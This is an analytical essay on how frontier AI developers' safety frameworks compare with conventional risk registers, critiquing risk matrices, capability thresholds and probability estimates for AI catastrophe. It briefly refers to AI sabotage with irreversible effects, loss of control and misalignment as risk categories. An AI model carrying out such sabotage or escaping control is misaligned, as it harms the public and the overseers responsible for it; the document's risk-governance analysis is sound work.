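Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets them for the misuse of models for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and for the acceleration of AI research. Its approach to misalignment is more exploratory. The company runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches a level. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, before release. For the AI research levels, it also conducts this review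 for large-scale internal use.

Several of Google DeepMind's capability thresholds refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so these thresholds in effect include a risk estimate. To say that a model has reached one of them, somebody has to judge how many more attacks would succeed and how bad they would be. The framework does not require anyone to publish that judgement as a number.

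### What the EU code asks for

All three companies have signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025. The code's safety chapter calls for both approaches described so far.

Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. They may give the estimate in numbers or words, as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. One of the code's examples is "probability: unlikely" x "impact: high", and another pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. A company could comply by producing the first kind of estimate in a few minutes, while the second kind might take months.

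Measure 4.1 covers how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For the code's four main risks (weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation), signatories must define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may add risk estimates to these definitions. They must also allow a safety margin.

Tiers and risk estimates can change separately. If a company opens a model to ten times as many users, the chance that somebody misuses it goes up, but its tier stays the same because its capabilities haven't changed. If the company installs much better filters, the probability of harm falls and the tier again stays the same, at least if the company defines it purely by capability.

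This arrangement is useful because a company has to record a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon even if the company thinks an attack is very unlikely. Impact tolerances work in a similar way for British banks.

The code leaves each company to decide how much the estimate should count, which is a weakness. A company could make the estimate central to its decision, or it could write "unlikely" and "high" in a document and then decide entirely by tier. OpenAI writes that it estimates systemic risks "where appropriate and practicable" by using its tiers, which makes the estimate hard to separate from the tier. NVIDIA, by contrast, calculates risk scores with a formula.

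A capability tier, such as "Can develop a novel pathogen with expert help", describes a source of danger. It does not measure impact in the sense that a BIA uses, because it leaves out how many people would be harmed, how fast, and when it would be too late to intervene.

### The frameworks as a register

The table below compares the three companies' documents with the columns of a standard register, with an added row for how each company combines its risks.

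| Register column | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Four capability thresholds; eight pathways for misalignment | Three tracked areas in one framework, four risk categories in the other | Misuse, AI research and misalignment |
| Likelihood | Words such as "very unlikely" | Estimated for three of four categories; no figures in the framework | Implied by "expected harm" |
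| Impact | "Catastrophic", in its plain meaning | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion; far higher in the Preparedness Framework | "Severe", without a figure |
| Control | Company plans for each threshold | Safeguards that depend on capability and deployment | Security and deployment measures for each level |
| Owner | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the whole report | Two subsidiaries are responsible for legal compliance | Internal governance bodies |
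| Residual risk | Rated in words for each threat | Acceptable or not, with a written justification | Argued in a safety case |
| Tolerance | No figure; benefits must justify the risks | "Acceptable levels", without a figure | No figure |
| Review trigger | Every 3–6 months, and within 30 days of finding a much riskier internal model | A decision every six months; earlier after a serious incident or material change (for EU models) | Significant new capabilities |
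| Aggregation | An overall assessment, with no published rule for combining threats | Mostly category by category | No published rule |

The control and review rows are the strongest. Anthropic's 30-day trigger is stricter than an annual review date, and it applies to models not released to the public.

Tolerance is the weakest row. In the data-centre example, a manager could compare a residual score of 6 with a company limit of, say, 8, but nobody can compare "low" with "acceptable" in the same way. Anthropic's test of whether benefits justify the risks has a further problem, because the benefits of a more capable model are large and easy to describe, and the company describing them earns money from the model. Anthropic does publish its reasoning, so others can disagree with it.

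The owner row makes ownership of risks look stronger than it is. Anthropic has a named post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving development and deployment decisions, but that person is in charge of the policy as a whole. A register normally assigns each risk to someone who has to explain why it went up. In the public documents, nobody appears to own "misalignment" in the way that the head of infrastructure owned the fire risk.

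Aggregating risks matters more for frontier AI than for a data centre because the risks interact. Anthropic notes in its policy that automated AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. Four separate ratings of "low" would not reflect this interaction, even if each were correct.

Developers already record some information about time, though the standard columns have no place for it. Anthropic's misalignment threshold concerns sabotage with irreversible effects, and the August report makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats under Claim 5. OpenAI similarly includes a risk in its Preparedness Framework only if the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. Both companies therefore distinguish reversible from irreversible harm, but neither turns that distinction into a deadline like a bank's maximum tolerable period of disruption.

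A risk update that Anthropic published in April 2026 looks most like a register. Its summary table has entries for the threat model, mitigations, outlook and overall risk. A reader can take in the table within a minute, whereas the document that followed in August is 186 pages long.

### How the written frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, at the French non-profit SaferAI, used 65 criteria to measure how closely twelve companies' frameworks matched risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18%.

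Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is consistent with the nearly empty row in the table. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, meaning checks by staff independent of the people running the safeguards. Such checks are one way to discover that a filter has been off for eleven months.

The researchers also calculated that a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 52%. Encouragingly, companies could close much of the gap by copying each other, but nearly half of what the researchers were looking for was missing from all of the frameworks.

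These scores are based on written commitments, so a company with excellent private procedures scores badly if its public document is vague, and a company that writes good promises scores well even if it ignores them. The criteria also reflect a particular view of good risk management. For example, a developer that rejects numerical tolerances on principle loses marks.

Since the 2025 study, Anthropic has replaced the policy it scored, and OpenAI has added a second framework. Anthropic's current policy includes an internal review and a roughly annual third-party check, which might earn some of the missing marks. However, Anthropic says the third party checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good.

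Low scores could mean that the companies are careless, or that the standards don't suit the technology. Ziosi and colleagues, in their Oxford-led comparison of frontier practice with established risk management, provide a way to separate these explanations. They sort the open problems in planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation into three types: questions on which scientists disagree, conflicts between frontier practice and the established frameworks, and shortcomings in implementation.

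Under that scheme, the missing internal audits look like poor implementation, because companies have known how to set up an audit function for decades. Estimating the probability of losing control of an AI system is a scientific problem, and good management won't produce a reliable figure soon. The missing tolerances are partly a scientific problem and partly poor implementation, because a company may be unable to measure a risk precisely and still be able to say how much of it would be too much.

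### The case for capability thresholds

Developers have good reasons for preferring thresholds to risk estimates. The most obvious is the Frontier Model Forum's argument that there is little history to estimate from. A company can test whether a model gives correct answers about growing a virus, but not how many people want to cause a pandemic and would use an AI model to do it.

Thresholds also let a company commit itself in advance. In January, before there is a finished product and a launch date, it can write down what it will do if a model passes a certain test in June. A likelihood estimate made in June is easier to skew, because someone who wants to release the model only has to argue that an attack is "unlikely" instead of "possible", and it would be hard to prove them wrong.

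Outsiders can also check whether a model has reached a threshold. Two laboratories can run the same test on the same model and compare results, but if they disagree about the probability of a catastrophe, there may be no experiment that would settle it.

Somebody still has to decide where to set the thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons involves people with basic technical training, presumably because they far outnumber expert virologists, which is a judgement about likelihood. The words "catastrophic damages" express a judgement about impact. The threshold combines the two judgements without showing the reasoning behind them, so a critic who thinks it is in the wrong place has no estimate to dispute.

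Thresholds can also miss dangers that come from combinations of capabilities. A model might fall just below the thresholds for both biology and hacking, but someone using it for both may be able to steal laboratory data that provides the biological knowledge the model lacks.

Companies can also revise their thresholds. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, and thezvi worries that the new wording covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts. He expects a company to change a threshold if its model crosses it in an apparently harmless way, and to be cautious with an obviously dangerous model even if it technically stays below the threshold. If he is right, these decisions already depend largely on the company's own judgement of the risk.

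Thresholds are probably most useful for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards and closer examination. They are less useful for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, since that depends on who has access to the model and how well the safeguards work.

Testing gets harder as models approach a capability threshold. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) says it concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated AI research. But it found it increasingly difficult to rule out that the threshold had been crossed, and the assessments involved were "more subjective than we would like". It had already decided not to rely on these assessments alone, and had promised a written report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than its previous model, Opus 4.5, whether or not the new model crossed the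 threshold.

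## What goes wrong when likelihood is multiplied by impact?

Multiplying likelihood by impact can rank a catastrophe below a much smaller risk. The probability of a loss times its size is the expected loss, but registers usually multiply category numbers instead. A 5 for impact is only a label for the worst category and doesn't mean five times the harm of a 1.

A 5 by 5 risk matrix is a grid that combines a likelihood category and an impact category into one rating. For example, each step up in likelihood might mean an event is five times as likely, and each step up in impact might mean the harm is ten times as large.

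| Category | Relative likelihood | Relative impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 25 | 100 |
| 4 | 125 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 625 | 10,000 |

A rare catastrophe with likelihood 1 and impact 5 scores 5, while a middling risk with 3 for both scores 9 and ranks higher. But the catastrophe should rank higher, because its relative expected loss is 1 × 10,000 = 10,000, four times the middling risk's 25 × 100 = 2,500.

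Other cells have the same problem. A risk in the lowest likelihood category can score at most 5, and 15 of the 25 cells score higher. Six of those 15 have a smaller expected loss than the catastrophe. One of the six (likelihood 3, impact 2) scores 6, although its expected loss is a fortieth of the catastrophe's.

### Why the ranks should be added

The category numbers form an ordinal scale, which gives only the order of the categories. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that nobody would multiply the words "high risk" by "moderate impact", but multiplying them looks plausible once they have numbers attached.

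Some organisations number the categories in the other direction, so that 1 is the worst. The catastrophe then has 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, which still makes 5, and the middling risk still has 3 × 3 = 9. Low scores are now the bad ones, so the catastrophe ranks first. Reversing the numbering has reversed the ranking, even though the risks and their categories are the same.

On a scale where every step multiplies the size of the risk, the category number counts the steps. To combine two such scales, one adds the steps, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

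log(likelihood × impact) = log(likelihood) + log(impact)

The steps also need weights, since they differ in size. In base-10 logarithms, a fivefold step in likelihood adds about 0.7 and a tenfold step in impact adds 1, so the right score for this matrix is 0.7 × likelihood rank + impact rank. The catastrophe gets 5.7 and the middling risk gets 5.1, which is the correct order, and the gap of 0.6 corresponds to the fourfold difference in expected loss. If the company added the ranks without weights, both risks would score 6.

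Multiplying and adding don't give the same ranking, although Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, writes that they do for the purpose of setting priorities. A risk with likelihood 1 and impact 5 scores 6 by addition and 5 by multiplication. One with likelihood 2 and impact 3 scores 5 by addition and 6 by multiplication, so the order reverses. For any given sum, the product is largest when the two ranks are equal. Multiplication therefore favours risks that are medium on both scales over those that are extreme on one, such as rare catastrophes.

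### What a consistent matrix looks like

Colouring each cell of a risk matrix green, yellow or red, instead of doing the arithmetic, has serious problems too. According to Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

One cause is range compression, in which very different risks share a category. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), an article in a petroleum industry magazine, describes a scale on which any loss above $20 million is "catastrophic". A $50 billion loss, roughly the size of BP's loss from the Macondo oil-well blowout, would get the same rating as one 2,500 times smaller. The problem could be far worse for frontier AI. If a developer's top category started at 50 deaths, the figure in OpenAI's governance framework,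 an attack that killed 60 people would be in the same category as a pandemic that killed 60 million.

Cox also asked what a matrix would have to look like to be minimally sensible. He measured probability and impact from 0 to 1 and defined risk as one times the other. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains his three conditions:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
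- Betweenness: a small increase in probability and impact cannot take a risk straight from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size get the same colour, at least at the red and green ends of the scale.

These conditions leave a designer with almost no choices, although they sound undemanding. Under the first condition alone, a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. Suppose they did share an edge, at a probability of 0.5, with red above it and green below, and both cells covered impacts from 0.5 to 1. A risk with a probability of 0.51 and an impact of 0.51 would be red, and its size would be about 0.26. A risk with a probability of 0.49 and an impact of 0.99 would be green, even though its size would be about 0.49, nearly twice as large.

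This problem arises wherever the dividing lines are drawn. Risks of equal size lie on curves that slope downwards, since a larger impact needs a smaller probability to give the same product. The edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curves always cut through the cells.

Together, the three conditions require every cell in the bottom row and the left-hand column to be green, and allow no red in the row above or the column to the right. A 3 by 3 matrix with three colours can have only one red cell, in the top right corner, and a 4 by 4 matrix can have four.

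This is awkward for extreme risks. The cell for the worst disasters in the bottom row, which holds the least likely events, has to be green, the same colour as the cell for rare, trivial harms. This is because a category such as "less than 20%" includes events with a probability of practically zero, and their expected loss is tiny however bad they would be. A company can colour the cell red anyway, which many people would think wise, but it then breaks the first condition and can no longer claim that its colours follow expected loss.

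It could also give the lowest likelihood category a floor, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year". That would exclude near-zero likelihoods, so the category's highest-impact cell could justifiably be red. But rarer events would then have no place on the matrix, and someone would have to distinguish a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 a year from 1 in 100,000.

### Matrices that do worse than chance

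Cox's most damaging result concerns risks whose probability falls as their impact rises. In his example, probability always equals 0.75 minus impact, and each scale is split at 0.5 into low and high, which gives a two-by-two matrix. A risk would rate "high" if it is high on both scales, "medium" if it is high on only one, and "low" if it is low on both. Here are three risks that fit this equation.

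| Impact | Probability | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

The risk with the largest expected loss of the three has the lowest rating. The same is true along the whole line. Every "low" risk has an expected loss above 0.125 and every "medium" risk has one below it, except at the dividing lines, where the two ratings meet. A manager who used the matrix to decide whether a medium risk was larger than a low one would always be wrong, while tossing a coin would make her right half the time. This is what Cox means by "worse than useless".

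He built the example to make a point, and real risks don't line up so neatly. But negative correlation is common, as Eight to Late observes, and there are several reasons to expect it among tail risks, the very large harms that people think unlikely and that have little or no past record. Small failures usually happen more often than large ones. A frontier developer probably sees people trying to get round its filters every day, and has never seen anyone start a pandemic with its model. The way people write registers strengthens the pattern. If a company splits one hazard into mild, serious and fatal versions, as Talbot does with slipping on a wet kitchen floor, the worse versions will nearly always be rarer. Selection strengthens it too, because few people bother to list a risk that is both unlikely and trivial, and one hopes that a company would already have stopped any activity that carried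 a risk both likely and catastrophic.

In Cox's example, the matrix overrates the extremes, whereas multiplying ranks in the first example underrated the catastrophe, so a company can't fix its register by moving every rare disaster up slightly. When probability and impact are negatively correlated, high-impact risks have low probabilities and low-impact risks have high ones, so their expected losses can be quite close. Ranking them takes fairly precise numbers, and a matrix discards that precision.

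### How people design and read matrices

These faults would matter less if careful organisations avoided them. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, whose paper the JPT article summarises, studied how the petroleum industry uses matrices. They found 527 papers in an industry database and dropped those from before 2000, which left 407. Of these, 68 both recommended matrices as a best practice and showed one in use. After removing papers that repeated the same example, they had 30.

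Five of the 30 papers numbered their categories downwards and the other 25 upwards, so real organisations differ on the choice that flipped the ranking earlier. Most of the papers coloured their cells inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. The researchers also found that slightly moving the boundary between two categories could reorder the risks considerably. They could find no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

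The sample contains only papers that promote matrices, so we can't use it to estimate how common these mistakes are across the industry. But one would expect people who promote matrices to show a good example.

Krisper lists 24 problems, labelled A to X, that run from choosing the factors to making the final decision. The count is a little inflated because several problems overlap and some would affect any method. Krisper accepts, for instance, that a quantitative analysis can also leave out an important factor, and that its users may also wait years to learn whether they were right. But one of Krisper's examples is worse for matrices than the paper claims. A car that leaks half a litre of oil a week scores 6, and a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months scores 4. Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 litres a year, half the plane's 200. Half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year,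 so the plane leaks nearly eight times as much as the car despite its lower score.

People also often disagree about which category a risk belongs in. *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) examines ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and their ratings still varied widely after they had spent a long time reflecting and learning. Ball and Watt trace the disagreement to people's beliefs and worldviews, so better category definitions would be unlikely to remove it.

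Readers have trouble with risk matrices too. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia et al., 2021) reports two randomised experiments with members of the British public. The matrices had five likelihood categories, each about five times as likely as the last, using the ranges from the UK's National Risk Register. In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw invented flood risks on a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, or a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew towards the top right, or read about them in a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks, such as which of two flood defences had reduced a likelihood more.

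The average score was 7.6 out of 18 with the standard matrix and 7.2 with plain text, not a significant difference. Only the logarithmic matrix did significantly better than text, and its average was only 7.75. These are poor results for a tool promoted mainly as a way to make risks easy to compare.

In the second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, changing the axis labels helped. One group saw axes labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. People with the ordinary labels averaged 7.6, and those with the larger numbers averaged 10.4. Some questions asked how many times likelier one risk was than another, which people could read straight off the new labels, but the improvement remained when the researchers left those questions out.

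Even with the better labels, the average participant got more than 40% of the questions wrong. The participants were members of the public looking at one or two risks at a time, so professional risk managers might do better. But boards and ministers also read registers, and many of them have little training in risk.

### NVIDIA's formula

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also releases its own models, publishes the complete formula behind its risk scores. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, define it as follows:

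risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1; low 2; medium 3; high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5; intermittent 1; permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5; rapid 1; instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5; hard to detect 1; latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5; uniform 1; random 2 |

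The highest possible score is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64, and the lowest is 1.

The first bracket represents severity but has no term for the size of the harm. If a model instantly and permanently deletes somebody's only holiday photo, the severity is 4, the maximum, which is the same score as for an instant attack that kills a million people.

The formula also has the same bias against rare events as the 5 by 5 matrix. A very-low-probability hazard with the worst possible values on the other two factors scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, the same as a high-probability hazard with middling values on both (4 × 2 × 2). On the frequency scale, a high probability counts as four times a very low one, when the real ratio could be many thousands.

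Including detectability in the score causes a further problem. If the rare hazard were easy to detect and confined to one place, the second bracket would fall from 4 to 1 and the whole score from 16 to 4. Krisper objects to a similar discount in an older engineering method, and asks whether a hazard is less severe just because we can detect it. Detection is useful when there is time to act on it, but NVIDIA's formula gives the same discount to an instantaneous and permanent harm, where noticing it straight away may achieve nothing.

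Simkin and colleagues include a sample entry for a model that could spread disinformation. Its initial risk is 49, and three controls (blocking toxic prompts, limiting how fast people can use the model, and watermarking its output) reduce this to a residual risk of 5. The formula can't produce 49, because 49 is 7 × 7 and no combination of the permitted values gives a factor of seven. The nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. The entry is only a template, so the 49 may be a placeholder that nobody checked, but a reader can't retrace how the controls reduced it to 5.

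The formula has some merit because it includes duration and speed of onset, which a continuity planner would want to know and ordinary matrices leave out. NVIDIA also doesn't rely on the formula alone. In an earlier screening step, it rates each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and keeps the highest of the three ratings. A frontier model automatically gets a 5, and an independent committee then has to approve a detailed assessment. Because NVIDIA keeps the highest rating, a good result on one criterion can't cancel a bad one on another, and the step doesn't require an estimate of likelihood.

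The formula dates from August 2025, and there appears to be no newer version. NVIDIA said then that it was not developing frontier models, which it defines as models more capable than the most advanced in existence, so a model that only equalled the best would not count. In December 2026, NVIDIA announced Nemotron 4 Super, an open model due in early 2027, and advertised "frontier accuracy" on tasks that AI agents perform. It also announced a Model Risk Bench to help businesses assess the models they use. This followed its October white paper with Microsoft on the risks of open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduces the white paper.

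### The case for keeping matrices

Talbot accepts Cox's criticisms, but thinks they mostly apply to matrices that people use badly or without other methods. He thinks the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating it produces. He only wants a rough sort, so that managers look first at the worst group of risks, and he thinks it hardly matters whether a risk is ranked third or fourth. He also insists on precise descriptions. "Terrorism" is too vague to rate, but people may agree on a rating if the description specifies the asset, the source of the threat, the event and the consequence. He would use cost-benefit analysis, rather than the matrix, to decide how to spend the money.

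A risk matrix that multiplies likelihood by impact is defensible for everyday risks. A company with 200 of them, mostly things like late suppliers and broken equipment, needs a quick way to decide which ones the board should discuss. If the matrix misplaces a few, the losses will be bearable and somebody will eventually correct the register.

This argument is much less convincing for a rare catastrophe, because the error can put it in the wrong priority group, not just the wrong place within a group. If managers treated scores up to 5 as low priority, the catastrophe from the first example would never reach the board. Talbot also tells assessors to rate the worst *credible* outcome, which for a wet floor means bruises or a sprain rather than a death. That advice is sensible for wet floors, but it would let a developer leave out an unprecedented AI disaster because it didn't seem credible.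 Talbot adds that matrices don't include timeframes and don't work well for risks that can change almost overnight.

The benefits of discussion also don't depend on the score, because people can describe a risk precisely, argue about its consequences and agree on who will deal with it without calculating one.

### Can the matrix be repaired?

The EU code accepts a matrix as a format for risk estimates, so developers have some reason to look for a better one. The easiest improvement is to replace the labels 1 to 5 with numbers that reflect the real size of each step. Sutherland and colleagues found that this helps readers, and it also corrects the arithmetic. On the 5 by 5 matrix, 1 times 10,000 now correctly ranks above 25 times 100. But the top category still has no upper limit, so range compression remains. A developer would also have to decide how much worse "catastrophic" is than "major",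 which an ordinary matrix doesn't require.

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) "strongly recommend" risk matrices to companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but suggest adding "global" as the highest level of consequence and giving consequence more weight than likelihood. In their example, a global risk with the third-highest likelihood gets top priority, while a risk with the third-highest consequence and the highest likelihood gets second priority.

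A company that tried to do this by raising the impact rank to a power would still put some risks in the wrong order. On the 5 by 5 matrix, squaring the rank gives the rare catastrophe a score of 1 × 25 = 25 and the middling risk 3 × 9 = 27, so the catastrophe still ranks too low. Cubing the rank corrects that pair, with scores of 125 and 81. But it also gives a risk with likelihood 5 and impact 1 a score of 5, and one with likelihood 1 and impact 3 a score of 27, even though the first has more than six times the expected loss. No power of the impact rank orders both pairs correctly.

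Koessler and Schuett avoid this problem by assigning priorities to cells directly. A company may also have good reasons to depart from expected loss, such as irreversible harm or likelihood ratings it doesn't trust. But their example doesn't cover a global risk in the *lowest* likelihood category, which is where a sceptical manager would put most AI catastrophes. The company would have to decide in advance that this cell is also top priority. Likelihood would then no longer affect the priority of a global risk, and the company could leave likelihood out of that row of the register.

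They also suggest replacing likelihood with vulnerability, meaning how exposed the company or society is if the threat appears. Assessors would rate this as high, medium or low, mainly by asking which controls exist and how well they work. For a novel pathogen, they might examine the model's filters, its access rules and whether outside laboratories can spot a suspicious DNA order. They can test some of these controls directly.

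Vulnerability is the more promising idea and is close to how continuity planners think, but it has weaknesses. Two risks with equally poor controls would get the same rating even if a thousand groups were attempting one and nobody was attempting the other. The rating is also wrong if a company thinks a control works when it doesn't, as Anthropic did with its filters on contractor chats. Koessler and Schuett suggest including the speed of the risk in the vulnerability score, but readers could then no longer see it separately. Vulnerability ratings are still ranks, so multiplying them by impact ranks would repeat the original mistake.

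Koessler and Schuett acknowledge another weakness of any matrix with a likelihood scale, which is that its ratings depend on how finely the company divides its risks. Suppose a company splits "AI-assisted bioterrorism" into 20 scenarios with different pathogens and attackers. Each is less likely than the whole, so all 20 might land in the lowest category and none would look urgent. Adding the category numbers together wouldn't recover the original risk.

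Krisper would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods. Assessors would give a range for each probability and each loss, and a computer would draw from those ranges many thousands of times. The resulting curve shows the chance of losing more than any given amount. A board might learn that there is a 5% chance of more than 100 deaths and a 0.1% chance of more than a million, instead of seeing both in one red square. It could then set a separate limit for each.

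As noted in the discussion below Eight to Late's article, probability and impact are both uncertain and often related, so multiplying them needs care even with real numbers. Suppose a developer can't tell whether its new model is weak or strong at biology, and thinks the two equally likely. A weak model would bring a 1% chance of an attack that kills 100 people, and a strong one a 10% chance of an attack that kills 100,000. Multiplying the average probability, 5.5%, by the average death toll, 50,050, gives about 2,750 expected deaths. Calculating the expected deaths for each case and then averaging gives about 5,000. Multiplying the averages underestimates expected deaths by nearly half because greater capability makes an attack both more likely and deadlier.

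Human extinction is even harder to score. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that if there were even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so a one-in-a-trillion risk would tie with a one-in-ten risk. A company can avoid this by using a finite number for severity, such as the eight billion or so people now alive, but its ranking will then depend heavily on whether it also counts future generations.

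Quantitative methods also need actual probabilities. Where past data is missing, assessors may have to ask experts for estimates, but Ziosi and colleagues note that researchers have hardly explored how well this works for frontier AI.

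## Can anyone put a useful probability on an AI catastrophe?

A frontier developer could replace its risk matrix with numerical estimates, multiply probabilities by death tolls, and still get a misleading answer. This method fixes most of the matrix's faults, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet, so there is no record on which to base the estimates. The developer therefore doesn't know how large the harm could get, whether the reasoning behind its estimate is sound, or how far evidence from last year's model applies to this year's.

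### Why the average harm can mislead

Insurers can predict next year's kitchen fires fairly well from past ones, because no single kitchen fire costs more than all the others put together. Harms whose sizes roughly follow a Pareto distribution are much harder to predict. In this distribution, the chance of exceeding a given size falls by the same factor each time the size grows tenfold:

chance that the harm exceeds x = (smallest harm ÷ x)^α

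The exponent α (alpha) controls how quickly large events become rare. If α is 1, harm of at least ten times a given size is a tenth as likely as harm of at least that size. If α is above 1, the average harm is α ÷ (α − 1) times the smallest harm. If α is 1 or below, the average is infinite, because each tenfold range of sizes adds at least as much to it as the range before.

Real death tolls have an upper limit. The table below describes a hypothetical type of AI incident that kills at least one person and at most eight billion.

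| α | Chance of more than 1,000 deaths | Median deaths | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 31,600 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | 4 | 179,000 |

In the last row, half of all incidents kill four people or fewer, yet the average is 179,000. A register that listed the "typical impact" as four deaths would leave out nearly all of the expected harm. The average is also unreliable, because it depends heavily on the assumed maximum death toll. Lowering that maximum from eight billion to 80 million would reduce the average to about 18,000.

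Past incidents would be little help. If a developer had records of 100 incidents, there would be an even chance that the worst one had killed fewer than 21,000 people. In that case, the average death toll in the records would be far below the true average.

Nobody knows α for AI harms, and it may be well above 1. But in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) think that the damage from each cyberattack probably has a heavy tail, with rare catastrophes contributing much of the expected loss. They suggest modelling the extremes separately and, like Krisper, see a use for the probability that the harm exceeds a given amount. Unlike an average, that probability can't be infinite, but it is still sensitive to α, varying about a thousandfold in the table's second column.

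### What if the argument is wrong?

Suppose a safety team calculates that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The calculation depends on an argument, and the argument could contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), showed how much this matters for very small probabilities. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is faulty, and the risk would then be one in a thousand, the total is:

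(0.99 × 1/1,000,000) + (0.01 × 1/1,000) ≈ 11/1,000,000

The risk is eleven times the team's figure, and ten of those eleven parts come from the chance of a mistake. Refining the calculation hardly helps, because even if the team got its figure down to one in a billion by the same argument, the total would still be about ten in a million. Independent checking would be much more useful if it reduced the chance of a faulty argument from 1% to 0.1%, since the total would then fall to about two in a million.

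Experts do make mistakes of this kind. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because one type of lithium that they had assumed would be inert added to the explosion.

The one in a thousand is the weak part of the calculation, since nobody can infer the actual risk from a failed argument. The correction also matters much less for large estimates. If the team had put the risk at 10%, a 1% chance of a faulty argument would leave the total between 9.9% and 10.9%.

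### Why a good safety record proves little

In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Engineers can test a plane's parts separately, and planes of the same design then fly for millions of hours on similar flights.

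A frontier developer has far less evidence. Suppose it has released 20 models without a catastrophe. Even if all of them were equally dangerous, a 14% risk of catastrophe per release would still produce a clean record about one time in 20. So the record rules out very high risks but leaves open some that most people would consider outrageous.

The models also aren't equally dangerous. The twenty-first may have new abilities, and those are the ones that worry people. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) compare assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They point out that engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power grid, and that an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered.

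Past safety is better evidence about a minor update to an existing model than about a large jump in capability, where a developer most needs the evidence.

### Modelling cyberattacks step by step

Researchers have tried to calculate AI risks anyway. Murray and Quarks work at SaferAI, the non-profit that scored companies' frameworks, and their team built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack. The scenarios range from amateur phishing emails to espionage by the most capable state hackers. Each model has the same basic formula:

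expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Increases in several risk factors multiply to produce a much larger increase in expected damage. If 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI increases all four numbers by half, the expected damage rises to about $101 million a year, roughly five times as much.

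To estimate each attack's chance of success, the researchers divided it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so they multiplied together the chances of each step succeeding, given that the one before had worked. They first did this for attackers with little or no AI, using threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. Then they estimated how the numbers would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from Cybench and BountyBench, two collections of hacking tests.

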